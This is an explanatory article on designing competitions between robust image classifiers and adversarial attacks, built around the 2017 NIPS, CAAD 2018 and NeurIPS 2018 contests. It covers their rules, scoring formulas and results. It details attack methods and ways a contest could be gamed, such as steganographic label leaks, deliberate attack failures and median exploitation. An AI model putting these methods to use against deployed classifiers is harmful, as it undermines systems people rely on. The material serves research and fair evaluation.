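# How to design a competition between robust image classifiers and adversarial attacks

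## What the competition measures and how its parts fit together

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "panda" or "bus". Competitions in adversarial robustness test how often classifiers still return the right label after somebody has altered the picture to cause a mistake. Entrants can submit a model or an attack. A model, also called a defence in the literature, is a classifier built to resist such changes. An attack is a program that alters pictures so that models mislabel them. The organisers run the attacks against the models, then rank the models by how well they withstood the attacks and the attacks by how effectively they caused errors. Three large contests in 2017 and 2018 worked this way.

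### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the change to an image that most raised a neural network's error, and found that a hardly perceptible change could make the network misclassify the image. The same change could also mislead a second network trained on a different part of the data.

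Most introductions use an example from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). They took a photograph of a panda and moved its colour values up or down by 0.007, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. They chose the direction for each value using the gradient, the rate at which the classifier's error grows as that value changes. GoogLeNet, a classifier for the ImageNet photo collection, then changed its label from "panda" to "gibbon", as shown in the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), which reproduces the picture.

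One explanation for why adversarial attacks work is that many tiny changes add up. Suppose a model multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and sums the results, and the weights have average size *m*. Shifting every value by ε in the harmful direction changes the sum by ε × *m* × *n*. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so with weights averaging 0.01 in size, shifts of 0.007 change the sum by about 0.86. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out.

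An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to make it output one particular wrong label. The targeted task is harder, since any targeted success would also count as an untargeted one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the best untargeted attack in the 2017 contest succeeded in 78% of its attempts and the best targeted attack in 40%.

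Any attack could win by replacing the panda with a photograph of a bus, so a contest has to limit or measure the change. Perturbation size is the distance between the original and the altered image. The L-infinity norm measures it as the largest change to any single value. The L2 norm measures it as the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

The two norms can rank the same changes in opposite orders. If colour values run from 0 to 1, shifting all 12,288 values of the small image by 4/255 has an L-infinity size of 0.016 and an L2 size of 1.74. Changing just one value of the original image from 0 to 1 has a size of 1 under both norms, which is about 64 times larger than the first change under L-infinity but smaller under L2. A model can also be strong under one norm and weak under the other. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients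 Give a False Sense of Security*, point out that training only on L-infinity changes gives limited robustness to other kinds of change.

Neither norm matches real threats very well. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) defend such limits anyway in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, arguing that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

### How much an attack can learn about the model

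In a white-box attack on the panda image, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, so they can work out directly which way to change each pixel value.

A decision-based attack sends the model an input, which counts as one query, and gets back only a label. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) showed in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that labels alone can be enough to fool a model. Their Boundary Attack starts from an image that the model already labels as something other than a panda, such as random coloured dots. It takes small random steps towards the real photograph and keeps only those that leave the label wrong. On ResNet-50, an ordinary ImageNet classifier with no defence, the median squared distance between the attack's final image and the original was less than half that of one well-known gradient-based attack and about a third larger than that of another,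 but the Boundary Attack needed a great many queries.

A transfer attack needs no access to the target classifier. The attacker alters a panda image so that other classifiers mislabel it, and hopes that the target does too. Kurakin and colleagues say that the share of adversarial examples that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data.

An attack with more access to the model should do at least as well as one with less. If a transfer or decision-based attack beats a white-box attack on some model, the likely reason is gradient masking. This means that adversarial examples still exist, but the model's gradients no longer lead towards them. Masking is easy to produce by accident and has misled many people who tested their own defences.

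### Why organisers bring in independent attackers

A single successful permitted attack is enough to refute a defence, so its developer has to show that no such attack works. When the developer's own attacks fail, either the model is robust or the attacks are poor, and the test results can look the same either way. Carlini and colleagues add that people who have put great effort into a defence can easily assume that it works.

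Researchers have often overestimated the robustness of their own defences. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the team broke six of these completely and one partly. Researchers then began testing with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) used well-known tools to circumvent all thirteen of the newer defences it examined, almost all of which had passed adaptive tests by their own designers. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), a standard set of attacks succeeded 52% of the time against that defence on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images, and an adaptive attack succeeded more than 85% of the time.

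The standard set of attacks was AutoAttack, a fixed group of four. The RobustBench leaderboard uses it to rank robust classifiers, and *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 30 ImageNet models on that leaderboard. As an example of current performance, *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists a 2024 model that correctly labels 79.1% of unaltered ImageNet photographs, and 53.1% under AutoAttack with L-infinity changes of up to 4/255. A fixed suite takes few resources to run and anyone can repeat the test, but it isn't tuned to break the specific model being tested.

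Kurakin and colleagues place competitions between self-testing and mathematical proof as a way to evaluate defenses, because independent teams build the attacks and both sides want to win. However, Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, and a contest attack is a program that runs without its author. It can adjust to a model only through the queries it makes during a match or the revisions its author submits later.

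### The three contests

Google Brain organised the first contest for the 2017 meeting of NIPS, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS. It had separate tracks for models, untargeted attacks and targeted attacks. The attacks could not query the models, so they had to rely on adversarial examples transferring from other models. The proposal *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018) reports that 107 teams (187 people) entered the model track, 91 teams (153 people) the untargeted attack track and 65 teams (107 people) the targeted attack track.

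Its successor, the Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (CAAD 2018), opened in May 2018 as part of GeekPwn, a hacking contest in Shanghai. In *CAAD 2018*, Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), who won both attack tracks, describe the rules as nearly identical to those of 2017, apart from a larger permitted change and a tighter time limit. GeekPwn (2018) counted nearly a hundred teams. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), whose model won, report more than 20 defence entries and 48 attackers.

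The NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge ran from July to November 2018 with the same three tracks, but each attack could query the model up to 1,000 times per image, receiving only the predicted label each time. The organisers' paper, *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), reports 352 participants in the model track, 96 in the untargeted attack track and 63 in the targeted attack track, with well over 3,000 submissions in total.

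### The results table

A competition's results can be arranged in a table with a row for each model and a column for each attack, where each cell holds one result per image. One attack run against one model on one image is a pair-image, and organisers can estimate the resources a contest needs by counting these. Each pair-image produced a right or wrong label in the 2017 competition and an L2 distance in the Adversarial Vision Challenge.

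The 2017 organisers tested every attack against every model on 5,000 secret images. Submissions that crashed or ran out of time did not count as opponents. Kurakin and colleagues do not state how many submissions were left, but dividing their raw scores by their normalised scores gives 145 attacks and 105 models. With 5,000 images, that makes about 76 million classifications. The organisers could run so many because a transfer attack alters each image once, and every model can then label the same altered image. An attack that queries the model has to alter each image again for every model.

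Even a full table does not determine who won. The invented example below uses ten images, and each attack column gives the number of images that the model still labels correctly.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 10 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Model Q | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Model P has the higher average score, but Model Q does better in the worst case. A stricter rule would credit an image only if the model labels it correctly under all three attacks. Model P would then get credit for one or two images. Model Q could get credit for anywhere from none to six, depending on whether the attacks break the same four images or different ones, which can't be determined from the totals. Average and worst-case rankings also reversed in the 2017 results. The winning model averaged 95.3% but scored 11.8% against its worst attack, while the model in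 24th place averaged 87.2% and never fell below 53.6%.

The remaining parts of a contest determine which cells the organisers fill, how many images they use, and when they fill them. The Adversarial Vision Challenge had all the parts listed here.

| Part of the contest | What it decides about the table | Adversarial Vision Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Match rules | What counts as a valid result | Up to 1,000 queries per image, labels only |
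| Scoring formula | How a row or column becomes one number | Median L2 distance |
| Rolling leaderboard, updated whenever a submission gets its score | Which cells to fill for a newcomer | Five opponents, 200 validation images, the same for everyone |
| Refresh round, a periodic test of all submissions | Which submissions serve as the next opponents | Two rounds, each on 200 new secret images |
| Staged elimination | Which rows and columns to drop early | Ten images first, then 20 for the better half, and so on |
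| Final round | Which cells decide the prizes | 500 secret images not used before |

### Cost, fairness and a reliable ranking

Organisers want a contest that they can afford, that treats entrants equally, and that ranks the best submissions highest. With enough money, they could easily achieve the last aim by testing every model against every attack. Brendel and colleagues calculated that testing 100 models against 100 attacks on 200 images would take up to 925 days on a single graphics processor, assuming 1,000 queries per image and 40 milliseconds per query.

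Testing on fewer images saves money but makes the measured accuracy less precise. Halving the typical error takes four times as many images. If a model's true accuracy against some attack is 50%, a test on 10 random images will typically be off by about 16 percentage points, a test on 200 by about 3.5, and a test on 5,000 by about 0.7.

Cutting the number of opponents also saves money. Testing a new model against five attacks on 200 images uses 1,000 pair-images, compared with 20,000 for a hundred attacks. But the model's score then depends heavily on which five attacks it faces, and a model with a weakness that none of them exploits will rank too high.

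Fairness conflicts with both of the other aims. Testing every submission on the same images makes the comparison even, but entrants who submit often can tune their programs to those images. Using new images for each submission would prevent this, but one model might then beat another because it was tested on easier images. Entrants may also submit both models and attacks. TSAIL, a team from Tsinghua University, won all three tracks in 2017. Nothing suggests that it did so improperly, but a team with both kinds of entry could in principle write an attack that spares its own model and damages its rivals. An organiser can make that tactic less effective by testing each model against many other teams' attacks, which again requires more pair-images.

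## Rules for one attack against one model

In a match, one attack runs against one model on a set of images. In 2017, the attack finished changing the images before any model classified them. In the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, the two programs ran at the same time, so the attack could test changes to an image against the model before choosing one.

### A match without queries

In the 2017 competition, which Kurakin and colleagues describe, the organisers' evaluation program split the 5,000 secret images into 50 batches of 100. For each batch, it randomly set the maximum L-infinity change to 4, 8, 12 or 16 steps on the 0–255 pixel scale. The attack received the images, the limit and, in the targeted track, a target label for each image. It then had 500 seconds to return altered images. It did not receive the true labels, so Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks, used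 an ordinary classifier to guess them.

The harness then projected each altered image into the allowed range, using this rule for every colour value:

new value = min(max(attack's value, original − limit), original + limit)

If the original pixel value is 100, the limit is 8 and the attack writes 120, the harness changes it to 108. An attack that replaced the panda with a bus would therefore produce a panda with faint traces of the bus. The organisers could have disqualified images that exceeded the limit instead, but then an attack would have lost all credit for an image over a rounding error of one step.

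Finally, every model labelled the saved images. Since attacks and models never had to run together, the organisers could spread the work over 100 virtual machines, each running one program on one batch.

An attack gains nothing in this format by staying below the limit, because a change of 3 steps earns the same point as a change of 16. It must also work under different limits. According to Sharma and colleagues, the rules allowed any whole number from 4 to 16, and one team prepared its attack for all 13 values, although the harness used only four of them.

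Models also received their images in batches. All the images in a batch came from the same attack with the same limit, so comparing them could reveal something about the attack. *kaggle nips 2017 adversarial attack* describes a program that switched between two defences according to batch statistics and came 23rd in the model track. The 2018 rules prevented this by requiring models to process one image at a time.

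### A match with queries

In the Adversarial Vision Challenge, the attack received a 64-by-64-pixel image and its true label, and could query the model up to 1,000 times with any inputs it chose. The model returned one of 200 labels for each query. The attack then submitted the misclassified image it had found with the smallest L2 change from the original. The challenge set no maximum change, so the harness did not have to project images back within a limit.

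The harness divided colour values by 255 before measuring the distance, according to *NIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge*, Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry for the organisers' software. The top five attacks on the leaderboard of AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Untargeted Attack Track)* have distances from 1.600 to 2.293.

After its first success, an attack in this format can still improve its score by finding a smaller change to the image. Jérôme Rony and Luiz Gustavo Hafemann, who won the untargeted track, describe their method in the report by Brendel and colleagues. They prepared 11 classifiers of their own and ran two gradient-based attacks on each, which gave 22 directions for changing the image. For each direction, their program took larger and larger steps until the target model's label changed. It then ran a binary search, repeatedly testing the midpoint between the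 largest step known to fail and the smallest known to work. Ten such queries shrink the gap about a thousandfold. The program refined the best result with the Boundary Attack. If each direction took 15 queries, all 22 would use 330 and leave 670 for refinement.

### What each rule prevents

**The query cap.** More queries nearly always let a search like this find a smaller change, so without a cap the ranking would partly depend on who searched longest. The interface between the two programs returned an error after the 1,000th query. The cap pushed entrants towards attacks that waste few queries. Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong, who came second in the untargeted track, searched over 300 numbers instead of the image's 12,288. Their program drew a 10-by-10 colour pattern, enlarged it and placed it over the middle of the picture, where the main object usually is. The team that won the targeted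 track published a procedure that would take only three of the 1,000 queries. It makes three candidate images with the team's own models and keeps the best one that fools the target.

**Time limits.** Each model had 40 milliseconds per image and each attack had 900 seconds per ten images, both on a K80 graphics processor. These limits kept computing costs down, and the limit on models also prevented slowness from serving as a defense. If a model took one second per answer, an attack could make at most 90 queries per image before its time ran out. At 40 milliseconds per answer, a thousand queries per image take 400 seconds for ten images, which leaves the attack 50 seconds per image for its own calculations.

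Both limits excluded up to 100 seconds of startup time. The 2017 limit of 500 seconds included startup, so an attack that loaded eight large classifiers had less time left to use them.

Models must be stateless, meaning that they keep no memory of earlier inputs. If an attack began by sending the original panda picture to a model with memory, the model could store it and answer "panda" to anything similar for the rest of the match. The attack would then find no small change that worked, even if the underlying classifier was as fragile as before. The organisers gave this reason for the rule, and in their 2018 proposal they planned to test that a model's answers did not depend on earlier inputs.

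The rule also excludes some serious defences. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting attacks by the similar queries they send in sequence, and found that this easily caught the leading query-based attacks of the time. A typical system stores a summary of each query, and rejects a new query or bans the account if the query is too similar to a stored one. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that one such system, Blacklight, cut the success rate of some attacks to as low as 0%. Other attacks are known to get past Blacklight.

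A company that offers a classifier online might well want it to detect attacks by comparing each query with earlier ones, so the stateless rule makes the contest less realistic. But a match would be a poor test of such detection, because all the queries come from an attack and a model could reject every similar picture without being penalised for false alarms. Ordinary users also send similar pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which a detector may wrongly flag. An organiser who wanted to admit stateful models would have to mix in harmless queries and penalise models for rejecting them.

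Models should be deterministic, meaning that they always give the same label to the same input. Random answers would mislead an attack that searches for the point where the label changes. If each answer were right 90% of the time, all ten answers in a binary search would be right only 35% of the time. The attack could repeat each query and take a majority vote, but that would use up its query allowance. Randomness would also make the result hard to check, since an image that fooled the model during the match might not fool it again.

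The 2017 contest had no such rule. Its second-placed model, which resized and padded each image at random and averaged its predictions over 30 versions, would have broken the 2018 rules. Entrants in 2018 could still use noise if they fixed it in advance, as the organisers did in one of their example models.

**Network isolation.** In 2017 the organisers ran submissions in Docker containers, sealed software packages with no outside access. In 2018 the attack and the model also had to exchange data, so the organisers put each pair on its own small network with a very limited interface. With a wider connection, an attack might read the model's weights or send the secret images to its author, and a model could pass images to a larger classifier elsewhere.

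Isolation can't stop a program from hiding a message in the image. Ten bits are enough to name any of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. An attack could guess the true label from the original picture and write it into the lowest bits of ten colour values, changing each by at most one step. A model from the same team could read the bits and answer correctly, while rival models would process the image as an ordinary adversarial one. In 2017 each attack contributed about 1/145 of a model's score, so raising a model's accuracy against its own team's attack from 50% to 100% would have added about 0.34 percentage points, slightly more than the gap between third and fourth place. There is no evidence that anyone did this, and both contests' open-source requirements would have made it risky.

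### When a program fails

When a program crashes, runs out of time or returns nothing usable, the harness still has to record a result. The two contests used different conventions for this.

| What happens | NIPS 2017 | Adversarial Vision Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| An attack returns no usable image | The attack gets no point for that image, and the organisers drop it from the models' opponents | The harness records the distance to a uniform grey image |
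| A model returns no label | The model gets no point for that image, and the organisers drop it from the attacks' opponents | The attack counts as successful |

The 2017 organisers wanted to measure only classification accuracy. If a strange image crashed a model, they ignored that model when scoring attacks, so that the crash would neither help nor hurt the attack. The raw scores imply that 11 of the 156 attacks and 2 of the 107 models dropped out in this way.

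Under this convention, an attack risked little by running close to the time limit. If it missed the deadline on one batch, it could lose credit for at most 2% of its images. The third-placed untargeted attack took a median of 497 of the permitted 500 seconds. The models' scores could change more, because a single late batch could remove a strong attack from their test altogether. A team whose attack hurt its own model more than its rivals' models could have exploited this by making the attack fail deliberately on one image in 5,000. The attack would have lost at most 0.02 percentage points and would no longer have counted against any model. An organiser can avoid this by substituting the unaltered image whenever an attack fails, which keeps the attack in the models' test.

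The 2018 competition instead scored a failed attack as the distance between the original picture and a plain grey one. If grey is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the picture's values typically differ from it by 0.25, that distance is about 28, compared with 1.6 for the top attack on the leaderboard. This rewards attacks that first find any change that works for each image, even a large one, and then look for a smaller one. Rony and Hafemann's targeted attack returned a training picture of the target class when all else failed. That may have gained them little, since an unrelated photograph can easily be further from the original than plain grey is.

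Counting a model's failure to return an answer as a successful attack rewards reliable programming and stops a model from rejecting every input that looks suspicious. The drawback is that an attack can win by finding a bug. A barely altered image that crashes the program gets an excellent score for its small distance, although it reveals nothing about how the model classifies images. A fault in the organisers' network could look like a crash, so it would be sensible to repeat a failed query before recording it.

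### How the CAAD limits changed the winning attack

CAAD 2018 kept the 2017 format but changed two limits. The maximum change was fixed at 32 steps, twice the largest value used in 2017, and entrants knew it in advance. Attacks had to process 1,000 images in 1,000 seconds instead of 100 in 500, which cut the time per image from five seconds to one. A faster graphics processor made up for part of the cut.

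The 2017 winner, TSAIL, had used an iterative attack. It calculated the gradient for a group of eight classifiers, moved the image a small step in the harmful direction, and repeated this ten times. Each step kept some of the direction of earlier steps, which helped the result transfer to other models. Sharma and colleagues had to reduce the ten steps to seven to meet the new deadline. This version came seventh in a development round.

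They then turned to an attack network, a neural network that takes a picture and directly produces an altered one. Its author trains it beforehand against a set of classifiers, so it needs no repeated steps during the match. Takuya Akiba's team had come fourth with such a network in 2017. Akiba recounts in *NIPS'17 Adversarial Learning Competition* that the team trained it on 128 graphics processors. The finished attack took a median of 76 seconds per batch, against 423 for TSAIL's.

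Sharma and colleagues took a network trained for changes of up to 16 steps and simply doubled its output. They compared the two attacks on the 1,000 public development images, with these success rates:

| Model under attack | 2017 winner's method, seven steps | Attack network |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, no defence | 100% | 100% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, trained on adversarial examples | 98.5% | 99.9% |
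| NASNet, no defence | 92.9% | 100% |
| Winning model of 2017 | 69.9% | 100% |
| Second-placed model of 2017 | 71.5% | 99.9% |
| New model that keeps only the top two bits of each colour value | 60.4% | 98.0% |
| New model that deletes and refills random pixels | 60.8% | 66.7% |

Both attacks were built using the first two classifiers, so the remaining rows are the better test. The last model's resistance came with a high error rate of 22.2% on unaltered pictures.

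Sharma and colleagues attribute the network's success to the time limit, because the network had done its optimisation before the match. The larger permitted change probably helped too. Dong, Zhang and Yu (2018) came second in the untargeted track with their own attack network, which they compared with the 2017 winner's method under different limits on the size of the change. On a classifier that neither attack had used, the network did better only when the limit was above 8 steps. CAAD changed the time and size limits together, so we can't tell from its results how much each contributed.

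The network tended to make classifiers label pictures "jigsaw puzzle" regardless of their content. Sharma and colleagues programmed their own model to give its second choice whenever its first was "jigsaw puzzle", which raised its accuracy against their own attack from 23.8% to 42.0%. They acknowledge that they could do this only because they knew the attack.

In the targeted track they had no trained network and lacked the resources to train one, so the time limit determined what they could enter. They found that randomly resizing and padding the image before each step helped a targeted attack transfer, but only after many steps. Against NASNet, this version succeeded 0.86% of the time with 10 steps, 42.5% with 100 and 71.5% with 1,000, and the time limit allowed only about 10. Blurring the gradient at each step worked much faster, and combining it with the random resizing gave 45.9% in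 10 steps. A variant of this combination won the track.

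## Turning match results into scores

After the matches, the organiser has a label or a distance for each image in each model-attack pair, and must turn these into one score for each model and each attack. The 2017 and 2018 contests used three formulas to score models, and the 2017 organisers calculated scores with a fourth after their competition ended.

The invented example below has three models, three attacks and five images. Each cell gives the size of the smallest change the attack used to fool the model. Model Z mislabels even the unaltered image 5, so its distance there is zero.

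| Model | Attack | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| X | 2 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| X | 3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Y | 1 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Y | 2 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Y | 3 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Z | 1 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Z | 2 | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 |
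| Z | 3 | 5.8 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 |

Some of the formulas need right and wrong labels instead of distances. For these, we assume the rules allow changes of up to 2, so a model gets an image right if the distance in the cell is above 2.

### Four formulas for models

**Average.** The 2017 contest gave a model one point for every correct label and divided by the number of chances:

average score = correct labels over all attacks and images ÷ (number of attacks × number of images)

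Model X is right in 11 of its 15 cells and scores 73%. Y scores 60% and Z scores 40%.

**Worst case.** After the contest, Kurakin and colleagues also calculated each model's accuracy against the attack that hurt it most:

worst-case score = the lowest, over all attacks, of (correct labels under that attack ÷ number of images)

Attack 3 leaves X with one correct image out of five, so X falls to 20%. Y stays at 60% and Z at 40%.

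**All-or-nothing.** CAAD 2018 credited an image only if the model labelled it correctly under every attack:

all-or-nothing score = images that the model gets right under all attacks ÷ number of images

Y now scores zero, because at least one attack fools it on each of the five images. X withstands every attack on only image 3, so it scores 20%. Z withstands every attack on images 1 and 2, so it scores 40%.

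**Median smallest change.** For each image, the Adversarial Vision Challenge took the smallest distance that any of the five attacks on the panel had found, and then took the median of these distances:

model score = median over images of (the smallest distance over all panel attacks)

The smallest distances for X are 0.5, 0.4, 2.2, 0.6 and 0.8, so X scores 0.6, the median. Y scores 1.7 and Z scores 0.4.

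| | Average | Worst case | All-or-nothing | Median smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 73% | 20% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Model Y | 60% | 60% | 0% | 1.7 |
| Model Z | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.4 |
| Ranking | X, Y, Z | Y, Z, X | Z, X, Y | Y, X, Z |

The four formulas produce four different rankings from the same matches.

### Two formulas for attacks

In 2017, an attack's score was the share of pair-images on which it succeeded. In the example, attacks 1 and 2 each score 33% and attack 3 scores 60%.

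The 2018 challenge scored each attack by the median of its distances pooled across all images and all five panel models. Lower scores were better. In the example, each attack has 15 distances, and the medians are 2.6, 2.5 and 1.5.

The 2018 formulas therefore scored a model against the best panel attack on each image but gave an attack no extra credit for breaking an image that no other attack could break. An attack could also score well despite poor results against some models. With 200 images and five models, the pool holds 1,000 distances. If an attack does well against three models, those 600 small distances fill more than half of the pool, and its results against the other two hardly matter.

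### Average and worst case in the 2017 results

These are the 2017 model scores that Kurakin and colleagues published for the top five, for the model with the best worst case and for the organisers' best baseline:

| Place | Team | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TSAIL | 95.3% | 11.8% |
| 2 | iyswim | 92.4% | 25.2% |
| 3 | Anil Thomas | 91.5% | 26.7% |
| 4 | erko | 91.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | Stanford & Suns | 91.1% | 6.8% |
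| 24 | Rafael Moraes | 87.2% | 53.6% |
| 56 | Organisers' baseline | 77.3% | 1.9% |

TSAIL won despite such a weakness because the average covered so many attacks. Failing on every image under one attack would lower a model's score by at most 0.69 percentage points. TSAIL led by almost 3 points, so it would still have won if it had failed on every image under four more attacks.

A model's average score also depends on which attacks are entered. Of the 156 attacks submitted, 65 came from the targeted track, where attacks were much weaker. If fewer teams had entered that track, the models' averages would probably have been lower, even though the models would have been no easier to break.

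A worst-case rule would also have changed the winner of the untargeted attack track. TSAIL's attack caused errors 78.2% of the time on average, compared with 77.7% for Sangxia Huang's. But against the model that best resisted each attack, TSAIL's succeeded only 13.6% of the time and Huang's 34.1%, the highest worst-case rate of any attack. The rule could not have ranked the attacks in the targeted track, because they all had a worst case of zero.

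An average score measures how a model fares against a typical attack. A real attacker can choose which attack to run, so the worst-case score is closer to what that attacker would achieve.

### All-or-nothing scoring in CAAD 2018

An attacker who can try several programs on each picture and keep whichever result works is even stronger. The all-or-nothing rule, which Xie and colleagues named, scores models against this kind of attacker. Sharma and colleagues do not list the rule among the differences between CAAD and the 2017 contest, but it probably affected the scores more than the new time limit did.

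An all-or-nothing score can never be higher than the worst-case score, but it can be far lower. Suppose each of 48 attacks breaks 2% of a model's images, so the worst-case score is 98%. The all-or-nothing score is also 98% if all the attacks break the same images, but it is 4% if no two attacks break the same image. Adding attacks can lower an all-or-nothing score but never raise it, so these scores are not comparable between contests with different numbers of attacks.

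The rule particularly penalizes models whose answers are randomized. If a model labels each altered image correctly with probability 98%, independently each time, it has only a 38% chance of labeling the same image correctly under all 48 attacks, although its average score over the attacks would still be 98%.

Xie and colleagues tested the 2017 winning model under this rule, using the five best attacks from 2017, the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and CAAD's limit of 32 steps. The model's accuracy was 0.04%, or about 20 images. Removing two attacks, by Takuya Akiba's team and the entrant toshi_k, raised it to 13.4%. Those attacks had placed fourth and fifth in the untargeted track. The larger limit must account for part of the fall from 95.3%, because it makes every attack stronger, but Xie and colleagues did not test the model at the old limits. The effect of removing the two attacks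 is easier to interpret, since nothing else changed.

In the CAAD final, the entry by Xie and colleagues scored 50.6% against 48 attacks. The runner-up, which GeekPwn identifies as TSAIL, scored 40.8%. Every other team scored below 10%, and many scored below 1%.

Sharma and colleagues came third, so their model was among those below 10%. In their own tests, it had kept over 40% accuracy against both the 2017 winner's attack and their own attack network. But those tests used different images and only a few attacks, one at a time, so they were a poor guide to how the model would do when it lost credit for an image if any of 48 attacks fooled it.

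The all-or-nothing scores clearly separated the two best models from the rest but barely distinguished the others. An organiser who wants a meaningful ranking of the remaining models could use the average to separate those with nearly equal scores.

### What a median hides

Brendel and colleagues chose the median to keep outliers from dominating the scores. The distance recorded for a failed attack could easily be 28. If an attack needs a change of 1.6 on 95% of images and fails on the rest, its mean distance is 2.9 but its median is still 1.6. Using the median also softens the penalty for failure. If an attack's median is 1.6, a failure recorded as 28 affects its score no more than a success at 3, because both are above the median.

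The same property means that a model can be easy to fool on almost half the images and still score well. Suppose that a change of 0.1 is enough to fool a model on 98 of 200 images, and that the other 102 need a change of 3. With an even number of images, the median is the average of the two middle values, here the 100th and 101st, so the model scores 3. It would beat a model that needed a change of 2.9 on every image. If a change of 0.1 were enough on three more images, its score would drop from 3 to 0.1.

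A designer who understood this could concentrate on the easier half of the images and give up on the rest. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the winners did so, but no one could tell from the scores alone. Organisers can discourage this by also publishing the share of images that are still classified correctly after changes of size 0.5, 1, 2 and so on. Ranking by the 25th percentile instead of the median would let designers neglect only a quarter of the images, although images that are simply hard to recognise would then have more influence on the score.

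### Errors on unaltered images

None of these formulas has a separate term for clean errors, which are a model's mistakes on unaltered images, but clean errors still affect every score.

The 2017 formula averages results over 145 attacks, and an image that a model gets wrong before any attack usually stays wrong under nearly all of them. Misclassifying an extra 1% of clean images thus lowers the score by about one percentage point, more than the 0.69 points lost by failing completely against one attack. Entrants therefore have good reason to protect ordinary accuracy, even if this leaves their model open to a few strong attacks.

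Sharma and colleagues faced this choice. Their model that kept only the top two bits of each colour value labelled 89.3% of clean images correctly, while one that deleted random pixels managed 77.8%. The two-bit model also did better under a weak single-step attack, by 73.3% to 53.8%, but its accuracy fell to 2.0% against the team's own attack network. They first chose the two-bit model for its accuracy on clean images and under weak attacks. That choice could have made sense in a contest that averaged over many weak attacks, but under the all-or-nothing rule the model could not have scored above 2% on those images. They then added noise and the second-choice rule to repair the weakness.

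Clean errors can also make up a large part of an all-or-nothing score. One model that Xie and colleagues trained labelled 65.3% of images correctly when they were clean and 46.4% correctly under all five attacks. If every image it got wrong when clean also stayed wrong under at least one attack, almost two-thirds of its errors were on images it mislabelled even without an attack. The same network with ordinary training labelled 79.1% of clean images correctly, so training for robustness accounted for 13.8 of the 34.7 percentage points of clean error.

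The 2018 challenge counted a clean error as a distance of zero, according to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*. A model that mislabels more than half the clean images therefore scores zero, however well it protects the others. Below that point, clean errors push the median towards the images that are easiest to attack. If a model mislabels a share *c* of clean images, its score is the distance found at this position among the remaining images, counted from the most fragile:

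position = (0.5 − c) ÷ (1 − c)

If a model's score is the median over all images, with clean errors counted as zero, it can be located in the sorted list of results for the images the model classifies correctly. With no clean errors, the score is in the middle of that list. With 20% clean errors it is 37.5% of the way up, and with 40% it is only 17% of the way up. Two models that are equally robust on the images they recognise can therefore get very different scores.

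Models' errors on unaltered images can also distort the scores of attacks. If an attack can submit the unaltered image whenever the model already mislabels it, it gets a distance of zero for that image. When the panel models mislabel 40% of the images, the attack's median distance then depends on its easiest successes among the other 60%. An organiser can avoid this by scoring attacks only on images that the model labels correctly when unaltered.

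### What happens when somebody submits a copy

Suppose two more teams enter exact copies of attack 3. Model X's average falls from 73% to 52%, because it now does badly against three attacks out of five. Y stays at 60% and takes first place. Two copies of attack 2 would instead have raised X to 84%. The worst-case, all-or-nothing and median scores do not change, because a copy finds nothing that the original missed.

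Attacks have no such protection in either contest. If someone submits a copy of model X, attack 3's pooled median improves from 1.5 to 0.8 and attack 1's worsens from 2.6 to 2.9, even though neither attack has changed.

Similar attacks can skew an average score even when nobody cheats. Sharma and colleagues report that most 2017 attack entrants used repeated gradient steps against a group of classifiers. The 2017 average therefore counted variations of one method many times, which favored models built to resist it. CAAD's entrants could start from the published 2017 programs, which made near-copies even more likely.

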